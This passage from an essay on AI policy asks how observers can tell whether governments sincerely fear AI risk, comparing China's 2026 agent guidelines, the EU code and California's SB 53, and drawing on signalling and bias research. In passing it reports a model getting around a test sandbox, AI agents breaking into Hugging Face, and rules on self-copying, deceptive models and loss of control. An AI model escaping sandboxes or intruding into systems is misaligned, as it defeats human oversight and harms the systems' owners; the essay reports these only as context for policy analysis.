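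The Chinese guidelines show why observers should check the operative clauses as well as the principles. The opening section applies safety and controllability to the whole process from research to deployment, which seems to go further than the 2023 measures on generative AI. But a later clause bases the duties of filing, testing and recall on the setting where people use an agent and the effects it could have. An experimental agent inside a laboratory has no such setting, and no clause creates a specific duty for it.

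### The burden on leading home companies

A rule that imposes heavy costs on a country's own leading companies is unlikely to be industrial protection. This test can rule out only that motive, not content control or consumer protection, since Chinese censorship rules burden Chinese companies too.

SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Several of the companies most likely to meet both conditions are based in California. The law therefore burdens home companies, but the burden may be small. The legislature states in its findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily" adopted the kind of safety frameworks the law requires as best practice. If a company already spends $10 million a year on safety tests and a law requires tests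 worth $11 million, the law adds only $1 million to its costs.

Making a voluntary practice compulsory places some burden on companies, because they can no longer drop it when competition gets tougher. SB 53 also limits this burden, since a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Still, industry saw some burden in the bill. The trade association TechNet opposed it unless amended, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, which adds that some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes the earlier SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. The governor's veto of that bill suggests that there was a limit to the burden California's government would accept.

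The EU code is demanding. It describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing time for most risks, and it normally requires independent evaluators as well. But ASIS International, an association of security professionals, names Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the Commission's focus. The code therefore fails this test, as do the Act's duties for large models in general. One exemption also favours companies behind the frontier. A developer can skip the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. The exemption makes sense on safety grounds, because there is little point in protecting a model from theft when a better one is freely available.

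China's agent guidelines fall mainly on domestic companies, but officials offer those companies a great deal in return. The guidelines list 19 areas, from factories to courts, where the state should promote the use of agents, and call for agent app stores and pilot projects. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* adds that the guidelines came just over two weeks after Beijing blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus, and infers that the government now treats agents as a strategic industry. Many companies probably gain more from the guidelines than they lose.

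### Where a clause came from

Sheehan calls his approach to Chinese regulation reverse engineering. He breaks a finished rule down into its terms, concepts and requirements. He then traces each one back through the ministries that formalised it, the scholars and companies that debated it, and the Party ideology, foreign ideas or public events behind it. The method can show that clauses in the same rule have different origins, as with the provisions on news and on couriers in the rule on recommendation algorithms.

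The easiest test to start with is checking which agencies issued a document. The internet regulator issued the recommendation rule with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, whose involvement fits the clause on price discrimination. The internet regulator alone issued the 2023 draft on generative AI, and that draft's strictest demands were about content. The idea that humans should keep control over AI appeared in a 2021 ethics document from an expert committee connected to the science ministry. The idea was therefore in official use before ChatGPT, but it came from advisers with no power over companies.

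A rule's vocabulary can mislead, however. The Chinese company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted the term for their 2022 rule. Concern about deepfakes was the main reason for the rule, but an observer who traced its name would find a company that wanted to protect the technology.

The internet regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued the agent guidelines together. SCSP puts the commission and the ministry on the "speed" side of the Chinese bureaucracy. Their involvement fits the long section on applications, and the regulator's involvement fits the instruction that agents respect "mainstream societal values".

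People who worry about catastrophe led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter. In a joint statement, the chairs and vice-chairs say the Commission appointed them to this role as independent experts. One chair was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned that AI could escape human control. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters went back and forth over which risks to include. Early drafts also listed violations of fundamental rights, but the final four risks are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation.

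This is strong evidence of the experts' motives but weaker evidence of the Commission's. Officials who didn't share Bengio's fears could have appointed him for his reputation and accepted his text because most of the companies that had to follow it were foreign. SB 53 has a similar history. Its findings cite the work of an expert group on frontier models that the governor had set up. A clause's origin shows who first wanted it, but an observer still has to explain why people with more power kept it.

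### Choices that set motives against each other

Some decisions force a government to favour one motive over another. For example, a Chinese developer might want to let anyone download a powerful model that gives approved answers about Taiwan. A government that cares only about political speech at home would have limited reason to object, and one that wants Chinese technology to spread would welcome the release. A government that fears misuse or loss of control would have a reason to hesitate, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Blocking the release would therefore be evidence of that fear, since content control can't explain the decision.

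So far Chinese policy mostly favours open-source release. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) emphasises an open-source ecosystem, and the agent guidelines encourage companies and universities to join open-source agent projects. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, got around a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Two months later, the commerce ministry's draft export rules still provided for automatic licences for open-source releases.

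But officials who fear AI could still support the release of open models if they believe that defenders gain more from them than attackers. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, for example, the platform used an open Chinese model to analyse the intrusion because more restricted American models had proved less useful. Conversely, a government might block a release only to keep rivals from studying the model, and observers could mistake this for concern about risk.

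The agent guidelines also promote agents for dispatching electricity, maintaining the power grid and directing emergency responses. A government that thought agents might soon escape control would be slow to give them these jobs. Officials plan tighter supervision of sensitive sectors, so they evidently see some danger, but they treat it as manageable. Geopolitechs attributes a similar view to many Chinese experts, who think that limits on computing power, credit and access, along with a working off switch, would keep an agent under control.

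### What officials say at home

One test is whether officials give domestic companies the same warning they give foreigners. Officials who address foreigners may be trying to make an impression, while officials who explain a rule to domestic companies also need those companies to act on it. A warning that appears only in English is therefore suspect.

The agent guidelines pass this test. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official told Chinese reporters that highly autonomous agents had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour. In the same answer, the official cited the government's target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative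 development of AI agents* (2026), written for foreign readers, opens with the push for wider use of AI. If the government had wanted to impress foreigners with its fear of losing control of agents, the English article would probably have opened with that fear.

The test is getting weaker as more foreigners read what officials say at home. Sinocism has published this Q&A in English. Officials may also exaggerate a danger when speaking to their own public, for example to justify more surveillance.

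Observers can learn from how officials rank issues, as well as from where they mention them. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, shows when such a ranking is informative. In his model, one state makes demands of another and may go to war if refused. If only one issue divides them, words alone don't make the second state more likely to back down, because the first would call the issue vital whether or not it was. With two issues, the first state can admit that one is not worth fighting for, which makes its claim about the other believable.

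In his worked example, the rival believes there is a 60 percent chance that the state would fight over each of the two issues, and that the two chances are independent. The rival therefore believes there is a 36 percent chance that the state would fight over both, a 24 percent chance that it would fight over only the first, the same chance that it would fight over only the second, and a 16 percent chance that it would fight over neither.

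| What the state says | Who says it | What the rival believes before | What the rival believes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the first issue matters" | States for which this is true | 60% chance that it would fight over the first issue | 100% |
| "Both issues matter" | States that would fight over both, and states that would fight over neither | 36% chance that it would fight over both | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69% |

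A state that cares only about the first issue tells the truth because exaggerating risks war. If it claims to care about both, the rival gives in completely with probability 0.64 and refuses everything with probability 0.36, which leads to war. With the paper's payoffs, telling the truth gives this state 45, while exaggerating gives it an expected 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2.

The same logic applies to a summit agenda. A government that complains about loss of control, chip controls and tariffs together reveals little about its fears. If it offered to drop its complaint about chips in return for joint work on loss of control, it would be giving something up, and its rival should take the concern more seriously. But Trager models threats of war, not reassurance, and the result depends on the rival responding to how the government ranks its concerns. The order of topics in a law's preamble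 has no such consequence and may just be a convention.

### Three texts compared

| Test | China's agent guidelines (2026) | EU code, safety chapter (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic provisions | "Loss of operational control" once, in a list of technical risks | Loss of control is one of four compulsory risks; sandboxes against self-copying | Developers must report dangerous deception by a model |
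| Internal models | Covered in the principles, but no specific duty | Lighter tests during development; full assessment due before release | Developers must manage risks from internal use and send summaries to the state |
| Burden on leading home companies | Filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors, alongside support for 19 areas of application | Heavy, but mostly on foreign companies | On home companies, which already did much of it voluntarily |
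| Provenance | Internet regulator, planning commission, industry ministry | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | Legislature, citing a state expert group |
| Conflicting motives | Promotes open source and agents in the power grid | No release if risks are unacceptable, but companies define "acceptable" | Release decisions follow each developer's own framework |
| Issue placed first | Innovation, with security in a later section | The internal market | California's lead in AI innovation |

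SB 53 is the best evidence of risk concern among the three, mainly because of its clauses on deception and internal use. But it is evidence about California, and a foreign government wants to know whether Washington would slow down, a decision the state legislature does not control.

The EU code has more clauses that help distinguish between motives than SB 53 does, but one group of experts drafted the chapter containing them. The clauses on sandboxes, hidden abilities and self-copying should therefore not count as independent evidence of what the Commission believes. Europe also bears little of the code's cost.

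Foreign observers can infer very little about risk concern from the Chinese guidelines. Geopolitechs describes their approach as "deploy first, govern along the way" and observes that catastrophic risk is not at the centre of the document. This is only weak evidence against strong concern in the agencies that wrote it, because a government that feared catastrophe would probably still want a separate policy on office assistants and factory software.

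A keyword search for "loss of control" or "control" would give much the same result for the first row of all three columns. The differences are only in what companies have to do.

### China's move away from coal

Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, applies similar reasoning to climate change in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026). China imports more oil and gas than any other country, so energy security alone could explain its wind farms and electric cars. But China has plenty of coal, and Chan argues that a government concerned only with energy security would not make an enormous effort to move away from it, or work so hard to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. He concludes that Chinese leaders sincerely believe climate change is dangerous.

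Chan thinks Chinese policymakers could come to take large-scale AI risks seriously, as they did climate change, once they see those risks as a domestic problem, even if they don't expect superintelligence soon. Chinese leaders resisted binding climate commitments for years, and some commentators called climate policy a Western conspiracy to slow China's development. In his account, attitudes changed after twelve government agencies spent four years studying climate change's effects on China and published their findings in 2006, including a threat to the country's food supply.

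His inference about coal works only if no other motive would reduce its use, and several would. Coal smoke makes people ill, and *Trump Cedes the Energy Future to China* cites harm to public health and agriculture among Xi's reasons for favouring renewable energy. But the desire for cleaner air doesn't explain China's goals of peak carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 and net zero by 2060, which Noema's *Trump’s Climate Denial Is A Gift To China* describes. Filters remove most of the soot and sulphur from a power station's smoke but leave the carbon dioxide, so a government that cared only about air quality could keep burning coal with better filters.

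Exports explain why China makes solar panels and batteries but not why it would move away from coal. If exports were the only motive, China would expand clean technology and keep its coal, because its export industries depend on coal. The Lowy Institute describes coal bunkers 300 metres long in the desert north of Ürümqi, beside aluminium smelters and factories that make polysilicon, the raw material of solar panels. Breakthrough Institute's *Six Things the Climate Movement Gets Wrong About China* also finds that Chinese production of steel, aluminium and glass relies on cheap coal power.

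It has largely done so. Meidan (2025) told a US congressional commission in *China's Domestic Energy Challenges and Its Growing Influence over International Energy Markets* that Chinese energy demand quadrupled between 2000 and 2024 and that fossil fuels, mainly coal, met most of it. *Despite Progress, China Remains Tethered to Coal as Climate Change Pressures Mount*, by Clark, reports that China has recently approved and built coal plants at rates not seen in a decade. In 2024 developers began work on roughly 95 gigawatts of new coal power. Coal's share of Chinese electricity has fallen from about 80 percent in the late 2000s to less than 60 percent, but total electricity use has grown so much that China still burns far more coal than it did then.

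Price is another problem for Chan's argument. Building wind and solar power was a sacrifice when they cost much more than coal, but solar is now often cheaper, so a government with no interest in the climate would build it too. The emissions cuts in heavy industry also have another explanation. Since 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imported steel, aluminium and cement, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. This gives China a reason to collect the money itself.

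A policy that helps the climate and does almost nothing else would be better evidence. China adopted one in 2021, when it banned factories from venting HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants that traps thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The gas doesn't pollute city air, and destroying it doesn't save oil or help sell solar panels. China could still have adopted the ban for diplomatic credit, particularly because it costs little.

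Chan is probably right that Chinese leaders take climate change seriously, but the coal argument supports this less well than he suggests. It shows that energy security is not the only motive, but not that climate concern is the other one, and coal use shows how much the government is still unwilling to give up. In AI, the closest equivalent to giving up coal would be for China to stop giving away its most capable models, which it has in abundance and which bring it customers and influence.

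### Clauses written to pass the tests

All six tests become less reliable once governments know about them, because governments can then fake the evidence each test uses. Frankel and Kartik describe this kind of gaming. The EU code and SB 53 are public, and a ministry that wanted to look worried could copy their clauses on self-copying and deception within a day. It could also extend a rule to internal models without hiring anyone to read the reports, invite a famous scientist to lead the drafting, and have officials repeat the warning to reporters at home.

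Suppose that 40 percent of governments concerned about AI risk and 5 percent of unconcerned ones would require reports on internal models if no foreigners were paying attention. The likelihood ratio is 8, so an observer who put the probability of concern at 0.30 should raise it to 0.77 after seeing the requirement. If foreign analysts then announce that they are looking for such requirements, and the shares rise to 60 and 20 percent, the ratio falls to 3 and the same observer should raise the estimate only to 0.56.

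Enforcement is harder to fake than wording, but it is also harder to see from abroad. California exempts the summaries it receives about internal models from its public records law. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised and combined information on critical safety incidents. Observers will then be able to see whether developers report any incidents, but not whether the state does much in response.

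Tests that depend on a real sacrifice are the most reliable. A government that blocks the release of a popular model loses customers and influence whether or not its fear is sincere. But it can pass that test with little sacrifice if it waits until its leading companies want to charge for their models instead of giving them away.

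## How observers judge each other's motives in practice

The tests for separating motives assume that observers weigh a rival's rule as carefully as a friend's, but real observers have loyalties, settled opinions and little time. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how such people judge motives, though in party politics, wars and arms control rather than AI regulation.

### Discounting and bias

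Discounting a rival's caution can be reasonable, because a rule is weaker evidence of concern about risk when its author also gains from it. Observers are biased when they discount a rival's rules for mixed motives more than they discount an ally's or their own, without evidence that the cases differ.

Suppose an ally and a rival adopt the same licence requirement and gain the same side benefit. As in the earlier example, concern produces the rule with probability 0.6, and other motives independently produce it with probability 0.3. The rule then has a probability of 0.72 if the government is concerned and 0.30 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 2.4. An observer who put the probability of concern at 0.60 for the ally and 0.30 for the rival should now put it at 0.78 and 0.51. The ally's figure is still higher because it started higher, but the observer has given the evidence the same weight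 in both cases.

If the observer instead uses a ratio of 2.4 for the ally and 1.2 for the rival, belief in the rival's concern rises only to 0.34. That would be right if an unconcerned rival had a 75 percent chance of adopting the rule, compared with 30 percent for an unconcerned ally. A long record of censorship might justify the 75 percent figure, but dislike of the rival would not.

An observer can also show bias when there is no ally to compare with the rival. In the earlier example with q at 0.9, seeing the rule raises belief in concern from 0.30 to 0.31, and not seeing it lowers belief to 0.15. The rule appears about 92 percent of the time, so the observer's average belief stays at 0.30. An observer who would read a strict rule as repression and a missing rule as recklessness expects to think worse of the rival either way, which no consistent set of probabilities allows.

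### Prior opinions and the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used the deal in two survey experiments on the American public. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept information that fits their broader beliefs and dismiss the rest. Standard models, by contrast, treat a costly signal's persuasiveness as a property of the signal itself.

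Even careful observers would diverge somewhat. If two people put the probability that Iran is sincere at 0.60 and 0.10, and both read the evidence the same way, with a likelihood ratio of 2.4, they end up at 0.78 and 0.21. The gap between them grows from 50 to 57 percentage points. The sceptic could also argue that sanctions relief was a large enough side benefit that Iran would have signed for the money alone. Scepticism is harder to defend if the same person would take a friendly state's signature as proof of good intentions.

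The finding suggests that a costly AI safety law would mostly persuade foreigners who already thought the lawmakers behind it were worried about risk, and that the officials whose distrust drives the AI race would be the last to change their minds.

### Distrust in the laboratory

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play a two-round game without political context. They played for money in random pairs, which produced 8,046 observations. The software made each player either "benign", with stag hunt preferences, or "hostile", with prisoners' dilemma preferences. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and $0.67 for defecting against a partner who cooperated. For a hostile player, the two amounts were reversed. Anyone who cooperated with a defector got nothing.

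Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 for a correct guess, and stated how confident they were.

The experiment tested a theory by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who argued that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other. He said they should start with an issue important enough to tempt a hostile state to defect, but not so important that a benign state dares not cooperate. The results supported the direction of his argument. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth very little, and nearly 85 percent when the stakes were highest. If about half of all players were benign, the likelihood ratio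 of a cooperative move rose from under 1.5 to more than 5. Players also raised their trust more when the other player cooperated at higher stakes.

However, benign players cooperated much less than the theory predicted. Every pair of them should have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Averaged over the three trust levels, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40 percent. Even with high trust and the most favourable stakes, it was 54 percent. With low trust, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate at the intermediate stakes that should have helped them most.

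Part of the reason was excessive pessimism. Yoder and Haynes looked at benign players in conditions where cooperating first was the rational choice. When their partner cooperated, players who had also cooperated raised their trust by 0.254 on average, while those who had defected raised it by only 0.189. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators. In one high-trust condition, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating first but only $0.65 by defecting.

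The players represented no nations, had no history with each other and read no propaganda, so people can undervalue a reassuring act without any of these influences. The players also knew exactly what each type of player stood to gain. A foreign ministry reading an AI rule does not know what the government that wrote it stands to gain, so it has more room for both reasonable doubt and bias. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may reason better about such games than students do. If so, the experiment overstates the problem.

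### Love, hate and the other side's reasons

Members of opposing groups judge the two sides' motives differently. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked participants how much each side in a conflict acted out of love for its own group and how much out of hatred for the other. Each American participant rated one political party, while Israelis and Palestinians rated both sides. The table gives average ratings, which are best compared within a row.

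| Who judged | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 American Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three samples rated love as a stronger motive than hate for their own side, and hate as stronger than love for the other side, though Palestinians rated the two almost equally for their own side. Participants rated love and hate separately, so they could have rated the other side high on both.

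Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to respond in a certain way, not an error. But Democrats and Republicans gave opposite accounts of the same two parties, so someone must be wrong. People usually know more about their own side, which is a reason to be unsure about the other side's motives rather than confident that they are bad.

In a further survey of 498 Israelis, those who saw more hate than love behind Palestinian violence were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). The correlations are weak, and causation could run in either direction, since someone who opposes a deal has a reason to think the worst of the other side.

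In the last study, Waytz and colleagues asked 331 Democrats and Republicans to judge the opposing party's motives and offered a random half of them money for accuracy. Participants without the offer rated the other party 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love, while the offer reversed the order, to 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love. Optimism about resolving the conflict rose only a little, from 3.14 to 3.52.

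The effect of the money suggests that people judge harshly partly to express loyalty, and that they can stop when they have a reason to. It does not prove that the kinder answers were correct. It is also unclear whether officials are more like the people who were paid for accuracy or those who were not. Intelligence analysts are paid to be accurate, but an analyst may suffer more for trusting a dangerous rival than for distrusting a harmless one.

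Love and hate are also different motives from concern about AI and a wish to censor or sell. If the pattern carries over, officials will attribute their own country's AI rules to concern about safety and a rival's similar rules to self-interest. To test this directly, researchers could show people in two countries the same AI rule, vary which government they are told wrote it, and ask them to rate each motive separately.

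### Leaders and intelligence services

Evidence about real governments comes mainly from archives. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2013 article by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, draws on more than 30,000 documents and on interviews with former officials. It examines how Britain judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how the United States under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term judged the Soviet Union.

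Yarhi-Milo compared three accounts of how observers infer an adversary's intentions. Observers might look at costly behaviour, such as withdrawing troops or joining a binding organisation, or at military strength. Or they might pay attention selectively, according to their own theories and the habits of their organisation. The documents strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to the other two accounts.

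Because attention is selective, Yarhi-Milo expects officials who already hold hawkish views to dismiss a reassuring act, even one that requires sacrifice, as a trick or as a reflection of the adversary's economic or domestic interests. If a safety rule also protects domestic industry or the ruling party, hawks can easily attribute it to those interests.

Leaders and their analysts also look at different evidence. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo, leaders rely heavily on personal meetings and often ignore their own experts, while intelligence analysts concentrate on factors such as military capability. Yarhi-Milo expects leaders to neglect abstract and colourless evidence, such as the contents of military manuals, even when it is extremely reliable. A clause on reporting deceptive models is at least as colourless, so a president may judge China's fears by a conversation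 with Xi instead. Intelligence services may focus on chips and data centres, and neither may pay much attention to the rules Chinese companies must follow.

The archives record real officials making consequential judgments, so they are more relevant to governments than an experiment on students. But Yarhi-Milo does not ask whether the officials were right, so the cases cannot show how much of their suspicion was excessive. A clear test of bias would need two officials with the same initial beliefs who reacted differently to the same act, and archives rarely contain such a pair.

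Discussion within a government may not correct a bad first impression. Kertzer describes a newer experiment in which groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. Resolve means willingness to stand firm, so the result may not hold for motives. If it does, a committee that first reads a foreign AI rule as censorship will be slow to notice any clause with a different purpose.

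### Suspicion on both sides in autumn 2026

When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports the exchange and explains the suspicion behind the ministry's reply. Amodei had also written of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and had supported limits on chip exports, which some analysts already regard as a slowdown that the United States imposes on China alone.

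Western commentary often treats Chinese caution the same way, as a means of keeping the Party in control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a hypothetical in which Beijing responds to a rogue AI by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. Its summary describes China as relying on strict state control rather than fearing that it will lose control of the technology. Colville's argument about the meaning of *anquan* is a more careful version of this view.

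Each side has noticed that the other's caution is useful to the other, and attributes the caution to its usefulness.

| | American calls to slow down | Chinese safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to those who support them | Preserving the American lead | Control over speech and companies |
| Reading by the other side | An attempt to hold China back | Protection of the Party's rule |
| Grounds for that reading | Amodei states the aim openly | Most binding duties concern content |
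| What the benefit explains poorly | Slowing American developers too | Warnings about AI that resists shutdown |

Much of this discounting is justified. Chinese observers can tell that the American lead matters to Amodei. They also have good reason not to treat a company's fears as Washington's, since The News International reports that Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in the same month. Western observers are right that censorship could account for most of China's binding AI rules. Yoder's work on rising powers gives them another reason for doubt, because a rising power's cooperation may reflect constraints that will fade as it grows stronger. While China is short of chips, it gives up less by being cautious than it would if it had plenty.

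Either side discounts too much when it treats the benefit as the whole explanation. Someone who cared only about the American lead could campaign for chip controls without seeking limits on American developers, although a country that is ahead may also want both sides to stop. Similarly, even if censorship fully explains a Chinese rule, the rule is not evidence of indifference to risk. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that follows Chinese AI governance, told The Guardian that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei's position and the Chinese government's.

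Different beliefs about AI can produce suspicion even without hostility. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Americans interpret every development by asking whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human experts across most fields, is close. He says China's leaders have not been drawn in the same way to the conclusion that it is. If officials in Beijing think runaway AI is a remote prospect, they will naturally wonder whether an American who warns about it has another motive. They might be just as suspicious of a Russian who gave the same warning, in which case their suspicion would not be bias against a rival.

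Many Americans judge China from a distance too. Thompson describes a common argument that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, and that China will not. He has often heard people around the AI industry defend American strategy after admitting they are not China experts.

These public statements don't show what either government believes. A foreign ministry may think an American warning is sincere and still call it fearmongering to avoid pressure to slow down. The ministry could also use its wording against almost any American policy, since one sentence condemns both alarm and competition.

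A better way to look for bias is to compare how an observer judges similar measures by the two governments. When the United States restricted chip sales and China proposed restricting AI exports, both cited dangerous uses of the technology, and both measures could help some domestic companies. An American who believes Washington's explanation but dismisses Beijing's needs a reason other than nationality. One such reason is that the chip controls were expensive for Nvidia, while the Chinese draft would cost Chinese companies little. But an observer who uses that reason should also have become more doubtful about Washington's motives when it began allowing chip sales in return for a share of the revenue.

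## Whether a rule can reassure when its motive is unknown

A government deciding whether to slow its own AI development needs to predict what its rival will do. Knowing what the rival fears helps, but a government may race despite its worries or hold back for other reasons.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), describes a worried government that races anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad. It therefore goes ahead. A Chinese analyst who correctly judged that American leaders were frightened would be wrong to expect restraint.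 The leaders would hold back only if they put the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent.

### How much confidence restraint requires

Suppose restraint is worth 4 to a government if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if both race. These are stag hunt preferences, since the government would rather have mutual restraint than race alone. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p. Restraint is better when p is above two thirds.

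Suppose the rival has adopted a licence requirement, and the observer's belief that it is concerned has risen from 0.30 to 0.51, as in the earlier example. If all concerned governments hold back and all unconcerned ones race, the chance that the rival holds back is also 0.51, which is too low for the observer to do the same. But suppose the rule also holds back half of the unconcerned governments that adopt it, because they keep and enforce it for other reasons. The chance that the rival holds back is then about 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.5, or 0.75. At that chance, holding back is worth 3 on average to the observer and racing is worth 2.75, so the observer should hold back, even though it still sees only a 0.51 chance that the rival is concerned.

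A rule could reassure observers even if it reveals nothing about concern. If their belief that the government is concerned stayed at 0.30, the chance of restraint would exceed two thirds as long as the rule held back more than 52 percent of unconcerned governments. But the result is sensitive to the assumption that every concerned government holds back. If only 80 percent of them do, the 0.75 chance of restraint falls to 0.65, just below the two-thirds threshold.

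The threshold depends mainly on how bad it is to hold back alone. Two papers use different payoffs for the same kind of game, and the last column is calculated from those payoffs.

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Race alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
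| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11% |

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes a race so dangerous that even slight confidence in the rival justifies restraint. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies games in which players can make the wrong move by accident. It finds that misjudging a partner's intentions matters less in a stag hunt than in a prisoners' dilemma, because nobody in a stag hunt gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. This gives a foreign ministry only limited reassurance, since it doesn't know whether its rival has stag hunt preferences.

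In some situations no amount of reassurance would change the outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear the rival's victory more, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In a third case, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. The case that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust" is the only one in which both states prefer a mutual pause but hesitate for fear of being exploited, and the threshold calculation applies to that case.

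### Reassurance that leaves the motive hidden

Patell and Guest study a similar problem, in which a country is about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI and its rival is considering a preventive war. The leading country is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival can't tell which. In their signalling games, the leading country sends a signal of size m, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leading country can use its advantage to dominate the rival. Domination is worth V to an aggressive country and nothing to a restrained one.

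The table shows the results for the basic version of each game.

| Type of cost | When the leading country pays m | Does the signal reveal its type? | Does an aggressive country hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it uses its advantage | No | Yes, if m is at least V |
| Sunk costs | At the outset, whatever it does | No | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | No | No |
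| Reducible costs | At the outset, but it recovers the money by holding back | No | Yes, if m is at least V |

Sunk costs fail in the power shift problem because an aggressive country will accept any cost a restrained one would, then use its advantage anyway. Tying hands and reducible costs can reassure a rival without revealing motive. If domination is worth 10 to an aggressive country but would trigger a penalty of 12, both kinds of country hold back, and the rival has no reason to attack either. In a more complicated version, signals can reveal which kind a country is, but only if an aggressive country would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused.

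A possible change of leadership also matters in these games. Suppose the rival would lose 3 from a preventive war and 20 from being dominated. If a restrained country might turn aggressive later, the rival should wait only if the chance of that is at most 3/20, or 15 percent. This limit matters only when the penalty is too small to deter an aggressive government, since a large enough penalty would deter a government that turned aggressive later as well as one that was aggressive from the start.

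Finding such a penalty is difficult. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is a precedent for automatic penalties. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

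Their study also includes more modest measures. Washington could give Congress more say over first strikes, appoint officials with a record of restraint, or have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Each would be weak alone, but several together might be enough, because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. The rival needs only enough confidence to keep it from attacking until the strategic situation changes.

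### A second motive as a penalty

A side benefit makes an AI safety rule a poor signal of concern about risk, but it can also give a government a reason to keep its word, because losing the benefit acts as a penalty for dropping the rule. Suppose an unconcerned government gets 3 from mutual restraint and 4 from racing alone, so it would gain 1 by breaking its word. If it would also lose 1.5 in control over speech or protection for domestic industry by dropping the rule, it will keep the rule as long as its rival holds back.

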